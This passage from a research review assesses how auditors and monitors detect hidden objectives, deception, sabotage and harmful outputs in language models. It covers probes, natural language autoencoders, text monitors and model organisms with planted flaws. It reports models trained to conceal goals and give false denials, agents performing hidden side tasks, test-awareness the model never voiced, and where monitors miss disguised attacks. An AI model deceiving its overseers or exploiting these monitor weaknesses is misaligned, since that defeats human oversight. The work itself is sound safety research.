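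After the first release, the researchers found that a fault in the KTO data had caused some models to add a user's message to the end of their replies. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The corrected success rate with chat alone is 35.5%, down from the figure of about 37% they reported in March 2026.

### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) provide better evidence that access to a model's internals can add to an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each NLA from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that explanation alone.

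The researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. They then train the pair together, rewarding the verbaliser more when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation and training the reconstructor to reduce its error. The finished NLAs reproduced 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This training does not directly reward true statements, and the explanations often contain invented details. An NLA might correctly indicate that a text concerns a Korean dynasty, but name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but had no such check for claims about what the model was computing.

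Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the target with the reward-model objective. The investigator agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model than the one in AuditBench. It had to find the root cause by showing that the target knew of its odd behaviours as documented errors in reward models. Agents without the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

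In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and read the NLA's explanations of the response. Some of these described the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The researchers had trained the NLA only on generic text, so it could not have learnt about the invented study there. But they had built it from copies of the target, which had learnt about the study in its own training, and they think the NLA brought out this knowledge.

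The gain from NLAs depended on what other access the agent had. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the data from the first stage, which included the invented documents. Those agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched there. An auditor who can choose between kinds of access might do better to ask for the right part of the training data.

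Several choices may have made the NLA look better than it would in a real audit:

- The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.
- They changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. The change may be fair, but it makes some white-box reports easier to count as successes.
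- NLAs are expensive. Part of the training for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A comparison at equal cost would let the other agents spend the same resources on conversations.

The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. It mainly helped them connect those behaviours to a common cause. This could still help a developer, who needs to know the cause to fix the problem, but someone deciding whether to release the model might learn enough from the behaviours alone.

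Auditors can also use internals to compare two versions of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting. Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, however, which could explain part of this advantage. The method also requires the earlier version of the model, which outside auditors may not have.

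### Audits before release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs on models that Anthropic was preparing to release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

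This fault was visible in the answers, so the NLA helped explain it rather than discover it. The researchers didn't measure how long it would have taken to search the training data without the NLA.

On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, the NLA's explanations showed signs in 16% of cases that the model recognised the test, although the model never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% for a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the frequency of these signs fell or stayed the same.

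These results suggest that the explanations track something real, but nobody knows the true rate, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many cases the NLA missed. It evidently missed some, because on a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer cases than the model's own written reasoning revealed. This was probably because the researchers applied the NLA to only 50 tokens of each long response. They also accept that asking the model whether a transcript came from a test might work, but they prefer the NLA partly because a deceptive model could answer dishonestly.

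*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) separately tested the whole audit process on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, along with two benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. Two benign models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Because the sabotage was overt, the result is also little evidence of whether audits can detect hidden objectives.

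### A better behavioural auditor

Any gain from white-box access could shrink as behavioural auditors improve. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5, the model AuditBench uses as its investigator, to conduct better audits. Their early rewards led to false findings, so they had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. The most successful version spent half of its training on avoiding false alarms.

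The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 68.0 for audit quality. The trained auditor learnt to run controlled experiments, changing the framing or the scenario and comparing the target's answers, instead of pressing the target to confess. In training, the targets had behaviours planted in their instructions, but the improvement carried over to AuditBench's fine-tuned models.

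AuditBench measured its white-box gains against an agent without this training. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the 6.7-point gain would remain with a trained agent. Such training could also teach an agent when to use an SAE or an oracle, which might narrow the tool-to-agent gap. A fair comparison would train one agent with white-box tools and one without, for the same amount of time.

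### Why the results differ

Results for SAEs differed across the studies. Anthropic described interpretability tools as key to winning the 2025 game, but SAEs helped little in AuditBench and didn't reliably help in the NLA study. Differences in the SAEs' training data probably explain most of this. The SAE that worked in 2025 was trained on the documents that revealed the objective. AuditBench used a public SAE made for the original Llama model, and the NLA study used one trained on generic text.

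The results for prefilling also look inconsistent. Prefilling revealed two of the three secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' study more than 90% of the time, but without scaffolding it did not help the agent in AuditBench. Cywiński and colleagues chose their opening words using validation data and told the auditor what kind of secret to expect. The agent in AuditBench had to think of its own opening words without knowing what it was looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used prefilled replies to extract confessions, then trained the models not to give them.

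NLAs did well in a game where the agent had to find a root cause, which it could almost never do from behaviour alone. AuditBench requires only a description of the behaviour, which the agent could often give after an ordinary conversation. The two results are compatible if internals help more with explaining a model's behaviour than with noticing it. The evidence for this is limited, because it comes mainly from one target and from a layer that the researchers had good reason to choose.

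Few published comparisons measure the improvement from adding a white-box tool to the best behavioural method. Cywiński and colleagues did so when they added fuzzing to prefilling for the secret word. AuditBench covers far more models, but its agent never has a scaffolded tool and a white-box tool together. Its success rates for each model and tool allow a rough estimate of how often an auditor would succeed by pooling the results of separate runs. For the document model opposed to AI regulation, two runs with scaffolded prefilling would find the behaviour at least once 99.6% of the time. Replacing one of them with an SAE run would lower this to 96.9%. For any given model, the replacement helps only if the white-box run is more likely to succeed than another run of the behavioural method.

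## What have monitors of single outputs found?

Monitors assess single outputs instead of whole models, sometimes while the model is still writing. Most studies test whether monitors can detect lies, sabotage or harmful content, and only a few involve hidden objectives.

### How each kind of monitor scores an output

The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activations at a chosen layer. For every token, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. It then averages these totals over the tokens:

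score = σ(b + average of w · x)

Here x is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers choose w and b by fitting the scores to labelled examples. The probe flags an output when its score is above a set threshold.

A text monitor is a language model that reads the transcript and rates it, for example with a suspicion score from 0 to 100. It has to run its own computation on every output. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so obtaining them takes no extra computation, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out.

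Gao's proof implies that an ideal reader of the full text could match any probe, but only experiments can show how real text monitors compare with probes.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one of their probes on examples that contrast instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception by Llama 3.3 70B, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The AUC for distinguishing deceptive from honest responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

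Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary by the same team, reports that GPT-4o, used as a text monitor, performed comparably to the best probes when it read the transcript and judged whether Llama had been deceptive. The team had spent more effort improving the probes than the text monitor.

The 1% false positive rate may also understate how often the probe raises false alarms. The probe responded far less to unrelated chat, so the team suggested that it may partly detect text about deception instead of deception itself. If so, it would raise more false alarms on honest answers about sensitive subjects. It sometimes flagged a model that was honestly confessing to an earlier lie.

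Later research found that such probes depend heavily on how researchers train them. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. With the original instructions, the probe's AUC was 0.374 on a dataset where the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie.

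The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. They then wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. Picking the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average AUC by 0.108.

The gain of 0.108 is too optimistic for a monitor in use, because the researchers chose the best probes using the test results. The later conference version, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reports a gain of 0.032 for a single probe used on every dataset. It describes the 0.108 as a potential gain, which synthetic experiments suggest is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance. Both gains are relative to another probe, so they don't show how much a probe adds to a text monitor.

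### A matched comparison

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared how well four probes and two text monitors detected harmful responses in the same set of Qwen2.5-32B outputs. The probes and one text monitor, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, were trained on the same labelled prompts and responses. The other text monitor, Qwen3Guard, is a safety model with 4 billion parameters, used without further training.

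They set each threshold on separate calibration data, aiming for a false positive rate of 1% or 5%. The table gives the share of harmful responses detected, followed by the false positive rate on the test data.

| Monitor | AUC | Threshold aimed at 1% | Threshold aimed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.982 | 89.6%, FPR 3.9% | 98.6%, FPR 19.0% |
| Probe, last token | 0.972 | 73.7%, FPR 2.5% | 95.4%, FPR 10.4% |
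| Probe, rolling average | 0.971 | 92.8%, FPR 6.8% | 96.2%, FPR 12.2% |
| Probe, weighted by attention | 0.965 | 85.5%, FPR 3.9% | 96.8%, FPR 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 92.8%, FPR 0.2% | 98.3%, FPR 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1%, FPR 2.1% | 96.8%, FPR 5.6% |

With an AUC of 0.982, the best probe misordered more than three times as many pairs of harmful and harmless responses as a monitor with an AUC of 0.995. The difference was larger at a fixed threshold. When thresholds were set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the rolling probe and the fine-tuned text monitor both detected 92.8% of harmful responses, but the probe raised 34 times as many false alarms. The two monitors would therefore have looked equally good to anyone who assumed that both thresholds had met the target.

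The ranking changed when the monitors had to raise an alarm while the model was still writing. The fine-tuned text monitor caught 57.5% of harmful responses and flagged 16.3% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%, while the rolling probe caught 91.3% and flagged 1.7%. Whether Qwen3Guard or the probe is better depends on how much harm missed harmful responses and false alarms cause. Qwen3Guard also raised its alarms earlier, typically after 3% of the response, compared with 14% for the probe.

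Guan and colleagues also tested whether blocking flagged responses reduces successful jailbreaks. Harmless fine-tuning had weakened the safety training of a 14-billion-parameter model, so jailbreaks succeeded half the time. Blocking the responses that the rolling probe flagged cut the success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Blocking based on text monitors also reduced successful attacks.

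### How the comparator decides the result

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking when it compared how well monitors identify harmful prompts. Its probes had F1 scores of 86.9 to 88.5, while five language models had scores of 69.9 to 86.6. The best language model, GPT-4o mini, was only 0.2 points behind the linear probe.

The researchers trained the probes on about 69,000 examples labelled to the same standard as the test, but did not fine-tune the language models on that dataset or optimise their prompt. On ToxicChat, a dataset that uses a different standard for harm, the F1 scores of three probes fell to between 46 and 58. The probes' advantage in the first test therefore probably came partly from training on that dataset's definition of harm. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their text monitor on the same examples as the probes, and it outperformed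 them on complete responses.

Limiting what the text monitor can read has a similar effect. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain a falsehood that the context exposes. They tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some of the agents were also instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probes' scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

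The best probes had an AUC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The gap was much wider at a false positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe's detection rate for steps taken after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor using Kimi K3, a large open model. However, the researchers set the thresholds for that false positive rate on the test data, and Guan and colleagues' results show how much the rate can rise on new data.

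The text monitors could not read the agent's written reasoning or its system prompt. The researchers left out the reasoning because they expect it to become less informative in future models. This is a sensible scenario to test, but the result doesn't show that probes beat a text monitor that has the full transcript. If the activations reflected instructions in the system prompt, part of the probes' lead came from text that the monitors could not read.

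The same study includes a test closer to auditing. Eight models had learnt to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and the probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of other goals. A monitor that reads only the denial cannot do this, because the same words are true for one model and false for another. The main probe had a median AUC of 0.908. But comparing the probabilities that the model gave to an admission and a denial worked equally well, with a median of 0.913. This comparison requires access to output probabilities, but not to activations.

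One of the eight models steered users towards a particular cloud provider, but only if its system prompt said they were enterprise customers. In those conversations, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal. A probe may therefore miss a hidden objective in conversations where nothing activates it.

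Text monitors can also be better than the usual ones suggest. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used a base model, which is a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant. The answers came from an assistant with instructions to secretly wish the user harm while acting helpfully. Amram removed any answers that looked harmful, then calculated for each remaining answer:

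evidence = log P(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

The base model assigns the two probabilities after reading a short description of each assistant. Summed over 30 answers, the evidence separated the harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. When asked directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.48, and the model that wrote them reached 0.36. A researcher who used GPT-4.1 as the text baseline might have concluded that the answers contained no usable evidence, and that a successful probe had found information available only in the activations.

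The method suits audits better than monitoring, because it needs many answers and the auditor has to name the suspected intention in advance. It also failed to tell a secretly harmful assistant from a secretly friendly one when the assistants wrote number sequences instead of advice (AUC 0.52).

### Probes in a deployed product

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the tests behind the decision to use them. They combined nine error rates into a weighted average. False alarms on ordinary prompts got ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

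| Monitor | Weighted error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | False alarms on very long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the prompt | 2.21% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Probe that the team selected | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the prompt | 3.71% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
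| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 13.6% |

Some prompts contained about a million tokens, mostly harmless code. The simplest probe averaged over all of them, which diluted the few tokens that asked for an attack, so it missed almost all of these requests. Taking the highest moving average solved this but raised many false alarms, because a long prompt gives the probe more chances to produce a high score by accident. The selected probe, whose training data contained no long prompts, instead calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

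The paper's results table gives another of its probes a weighted error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash and Pro, although the text describes that probe as better than all the language models. The paper's more cautious statement, that its best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro, fits the numbers better. All the monitors were still vulnerable to disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

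### What monitoring costs

Probes have a much clearer advantage in running costs. Guan and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe. Kramár and colleagues put the running cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's. They note that running a monitor as capable as the monitored model on every interaction could double the total cost.

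These ratios assume that the activations are already available. In their blocking experiment, Guan and colleagues had to pass the responses through a separate 32-billion-parameter model to obtain activations, which removes most of the saving. Copying activations out of a running model seems to add little delay. Gao found no measurable delay for single requests and a slowdown of 0.067% for batches of eight. Kramár and colleagues found that including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

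Neither comparison includes the time people spend reviewing alarms. If a probe raises several times as many false alarms as a text monitor, the extra review time could outweigh the saving in computation.

### From a good AUC to a usable alarm

Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, in which an AI agent reads material where an attacker has planted instructions. The agent attempted each case up to ten times, and the monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would carry out those instructions. One probe ranked the individual attempts with an AUC of 0.92. But with its threshold set to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

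The sample is small, so the true detection rate could be as high as about 9%. Text monitoring did little better, detecting 2 of the 38. The result is therefore evidence that a monitor with a high AUC can still be useless as an alarm, but not that monitoring text works better than monitoring activations.

Part of the explanation is that the AUC describes single attempts, while the alarm budget applies to whole cases. A case produces a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scores above the threshold. If each of n safe attempts has a false positive rate of p, and the errors are independent, then

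false positive rate per case = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the false-alarm rate per attempt, p, is 5% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per case is 23% over five attempts, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten attempts would require a p of about 0.5%. If errors are not independent, the chance over ten attempts could be anywhere from 5%, when the same cases cause false alarms on every attempt, to 50%, when no case causes more than one.

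Evaluators also need enough sound cases to set a threshold with any confidence. Suppose they test m independent sound cases and set the threshold at the highest score. Let α be the highest acceptable false positive rate, and call the top α of all sound cases the "tail". If at least one of the m cases falls in the tail, the threshold is high enough. The chance that none does is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance below δ, evaluators need

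m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Independent sound cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten attempts at one case count as only one independent case. In another of Gao's tests, on an agent using business software, a probe had an AUC of 0.87. However, there were only 23 independent sound cases, too few to certify even a 10% false positive rate, so Gao set no threshold.

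With 59 sound cases, evaluators can set a 5% threshold, but they must use the highest score, which may be so high that the monitor detects almost nothing. More sound cases allow a lower threshold with the same guarantee. Evaluators can use the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 sound cases to certify a threshold for the last-token probe with a false positive rate below 10%, but the probe then flagged 14 of 75 new sound cases (18.7%). If both groups had come from the same population, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

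### Combining the two monitors

Gao also measured how much activations add to text alone, which most comparisons of probes and text monitors leave out. The table shows the share of target cases detected at thresholds certified for a 5% false positive rate.

| What the monitor predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
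| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Combining activations with text clearly beat using either alone only for high-stakes requests, where the gain over text was 26 percentage points (confidence interval 15 to 43). The text monitor in that test used only the words in the request, so a strong language model might have closed much of the gap. At a 10% false positive rate, the gain fell to 8 points and could have been zero. For refusals, activations did better than text, but adding text to activations did not increase detections.

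In a cascade, a probe scores every input and a language model reads only the uncertain cases. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites the cost of running text monitors as the reason for this design. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. The uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

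A cascade misses any attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless, because the language model is never run on it. It works best when most of the probe's mistakes are in cases it scores as uncertain. Running both monitors on everything and raising an alarm if either does avoids this problem, but it takes more compute and can produce more false alarms.

The value of such a combination depends on how far the monitors' mistakes overlap, which researchers seldom report. In Guan and colleagues' test with the threshold aimed at 1%, Qwen3Guard missed 4.9% of harmful responses and the rolling probe missed 7.2%. The published rates don't show how many responses both missed, so adding the probe to Qwen3Guard could raise detection by anywhere from zero, if the probe missed everything Qwen3Guard missed, to 4.9 percentage points, if they never missed the same response. It would also raise the false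 positive rate from 2.1% to between 6.8% and 8.9%. Researchers who have run both monitors on the same responses could find the probe's incremental value by counting the harmful and harmless responses that only the probe flagged.

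## Would a gain measured on planted flaws hold for a real model?

Almost all the evidence on white-box audits comes from models whose flaws researchers planted, but developers and governments want to find flaws that nobody planted. A tool might be much better at finding planted flaws than unplanted ones. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s.

### Clear-cut cases in medicine

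In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless, and they blamed much of the problem on the choice of patients. Researchers often compared people who clearly had a disease with people who were clearly healthy, an error now called spectrum bias. In practice, doctors test people with vague symptoms, some of whom have early disease and some a different illness that can produce the same result. One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that at first seemed to detect bowel cancer well. It misses many early cancers, and smoking and liver disease can also raise it.

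Lijmer and colleagues estimated its size in 1999 from 184 studies of diagnostic tests. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group reported odds ratios about three times as high as studies of the people who would normally take the test (confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test with a true odds ratio of 10 detects 53% of cases at a false positive rate of 10%, by the formula given earlier. If a study inflated the odds ratio to 30, the test would appear to detect 77%.

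Model organisms resemble the known patients in those studies, because researchers train the model until it shows the flaw reliably and often compare it with an ordinary model. However, this could bias the measured incremental value in either direction. The gain from white-box access will look too large if planted flaws are unusually easy to see in activations, and too small if they are unusually easy to see in behaviour, because the baseline will then be too high.

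### Traces of fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a flaw by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on material almost entirely about that flaw. Minder and colleagues found that this leaves clear traces. They averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned versions' activations on unrelated text, amplified it, and added it to the model's activations while it was writing. This often revealed what the fine-tuning had been about. A model that picked up an objective during long and varied training might have no such trace.

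Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated data into the training, even at one part in eleven, weakened the trace. Mixing in such data seemed an easy way to make model organisms more realistic.

### The model organism lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the results of white-box tools depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. They used two small open models, with about a billion parameters each, and planted each of three harmless behaviours in seven ways: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military topics.

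Six of the methods train a finished model further. The training material is conversations that show the behaviour, invented documents that describe it, or pairs of responses from which the model learns to prefer the one that shows it. The researchers used each kind of material alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh method, which they call integrated training, they repeated a stage of the developer's original training after changing some of the data to fit the behaviour. This method comes closest to how a model might acquire a flaw by accident.

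A model may be easier to catch just because it shows its behaviour more often. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates on relevant prompts, mostly within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. On irrelevant prompts, the models showed their behaviours 0.14% of the time on average.

In total they trained 61 models this way, and they made another 96 "students" by distillation, which means training a fresh model on conversations written by a teacher model. They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which adjusts the logit lens for differences between layers. In the main tests, each tool used the difference between a model's activations and those of the model it came from. The table shows how often an investigator identified the planted behaviour from an activation oracle's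 answers.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success with an oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

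The same tool was therefore about two and a half times as successful on directly trained models as on students, although the researchers had matched how often the models showed the behaviour. They suggest that narrow fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model, and that a student may not pick up this mark because it learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers. They did not test this explanation.

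No method of planting was consistently the easiest or hardest to detect. The ranking varied with the behaviour, the tool and the base model, although integrated training nearly always gave one of the two lowest scores for oracles and steering. Mixing in unrelated data lowered detection less reliably than Minder and colleagues' results suggested. In eight comparisons using oracles, it clearly lowered success in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. For the submarine behaviour, the results differed when the researchers changed only how they generated the training data. Shuffling the data made much less difference, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the pattern, though the researchers checked this only for the cake facts.

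These results make it hard to generalise from benchmarks that plant flaws in only a few ways. AuditBench, for example, planted its behaviours by training models on conversations and documents, and its clearest white-box gain came from one group of the document-trained models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways, including student models whose teachers were trained on preference pairs. Such students are cheap to make and hard to interpret.

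However, their study doesn't measure how much the tools add to good behavioural testing. They confirmed that a language model could rarely guess the behaviour from answers to unrelated prompts, and excluded a group of models where it often could. But an auditor who asked one of these models to suggest a dinner might soon have noticed the Italian food. The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with its predecessor, and a suitable predecessor may not exist for a real frontier model. Detecting harmless habits in very small models also doesn't show how well the tools would detect a concealed objective in a large one.

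### Organisms damaged by their training

Planting a flaw can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a good model organism should show the flaw under the right conditions, keep the original model's abilities, and otherwise write and compute much as the original does. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the first property, but few had measured the others.

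Researchers checked 80 of the models from *Pando*, the experiment with planted decision rules. These models averaged 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of conversation quality, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The researchers then planted the same rules again using preference pairs, which restored much of what the models had lost.

The logit lens, one of the white-box tools, improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had improved most. Changes in these and the other quality measures explained an extra 25% of the variation in its results. Among 19 models from the lottery study, the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Damage may therefore have made the logit lens look less useful in *Pando* than it would be on a healthy model. But 19 models with only three behaviours between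 them are weak evidence that the damage was the cause.

The damage affected behavioural testing too. One of the *Pando* models trained only on decisions gave no reason when an auditor asked for one. The retrained version did give a reason, and the audit went better. Part of any white-box gain measured on the damaged model would therefore come from its limited ability to answer questions.

Wang and colleagues propose repairing such models by merging them with the original:

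merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

Setting q to 1 leaves the flawed model unchanged, and lowering it to 0 removes the flaw. An evaluator can look for a value in between that keeps the flaw but restores most of the lost abilities. The researchers tried this on a new set of models with biases in medical reasoning, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. Merging preserved abilities and naturalness better, and the quality measures again correlated with how well an investigator agent found the bias.

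In one study, more realistic training made behaviours harder to find with an activation oracle, but in the other, models closer to the original were easier to read with the logit lens. Evaluators therefore can't correct for unrealistic model organisms by reducing every white-box gain by a fixed amount.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

One way around the problem is to study odd behaviours that models already have. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did this with a system that runs in four steps:

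1. The model under study answers each of tens of thousands of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real users' conversations.
2. A second language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how each edit changes the rate of the behaviour.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

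For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers turned these experiments into a test for white-box tools. A predictor agent reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved it by at most 15. Some agents see only the conversation, while others can also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE up to five times.

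The conversation alone is a strong baseline, and none of the three tools improved on it for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from three companies. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but there was still no gain.

The tools changed the agents' predictions and sometimes improved them, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the benefit. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's explanations explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

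Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools had done better on planted flaws. An auditor looking for a secret word can search the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. With a natural behaviour, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

They also re-examined four cases in which researchers had used NLAs to explain a model's behaviour, including the English question that Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. In each case, a language model could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. Neither a guess nor an NLA's explanation is proof. In the Russian case, the search of the training data confirmed the cause.

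The test has its own spectrum problem. Its behaviours differ from hidden objectives because their causes are in the prompt, where the predictor can read them, and the models weren't trying to conceal anything. The researchers also excluded steering, since altering the activations would come close to running the experiment. The next table compares the available test cases with the target.

| Test case | Origin of the flaw | Concealed? | Is the truth known? |
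|---|---|---|---|
| Model organism in an auditing game | Narrow fine-tuning | Usually | Yes |
| Integrated or distilled model organism | More realistic training | No | Yes |
| Natural behaviour | Ordinary training | No | Yes, from experiments |
| Hidden objective in a released model | Ordinary training | Yes | No |

### Estimating accuracy without the truth

Nobody knows which released models have hidden objectives, so evaluators can't calculate a tool's true and false positive rates on them directly. Doctors have the same difficulty with latent tuberculosis, because no reference test for it is always right. Ling and colleagues used a latent class model, which treats each patient's true state as unknown and estimates it from how often two imperfect tests agree.

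An invented example shows what the method can recover. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 released models with both behavioural testing and a white-box tool. The auditors see only the second column of this table. The last two columns give two possible truths.

| Flagged by | Models | With a hidden objective, case A | With a hidden objective, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 49 | 40 | 45 |
| Behavioural testing only | 121 | 40 | 45 |
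| White-box tool only | 91 | 10 | 55 |
| Neither | 739 | 10 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |

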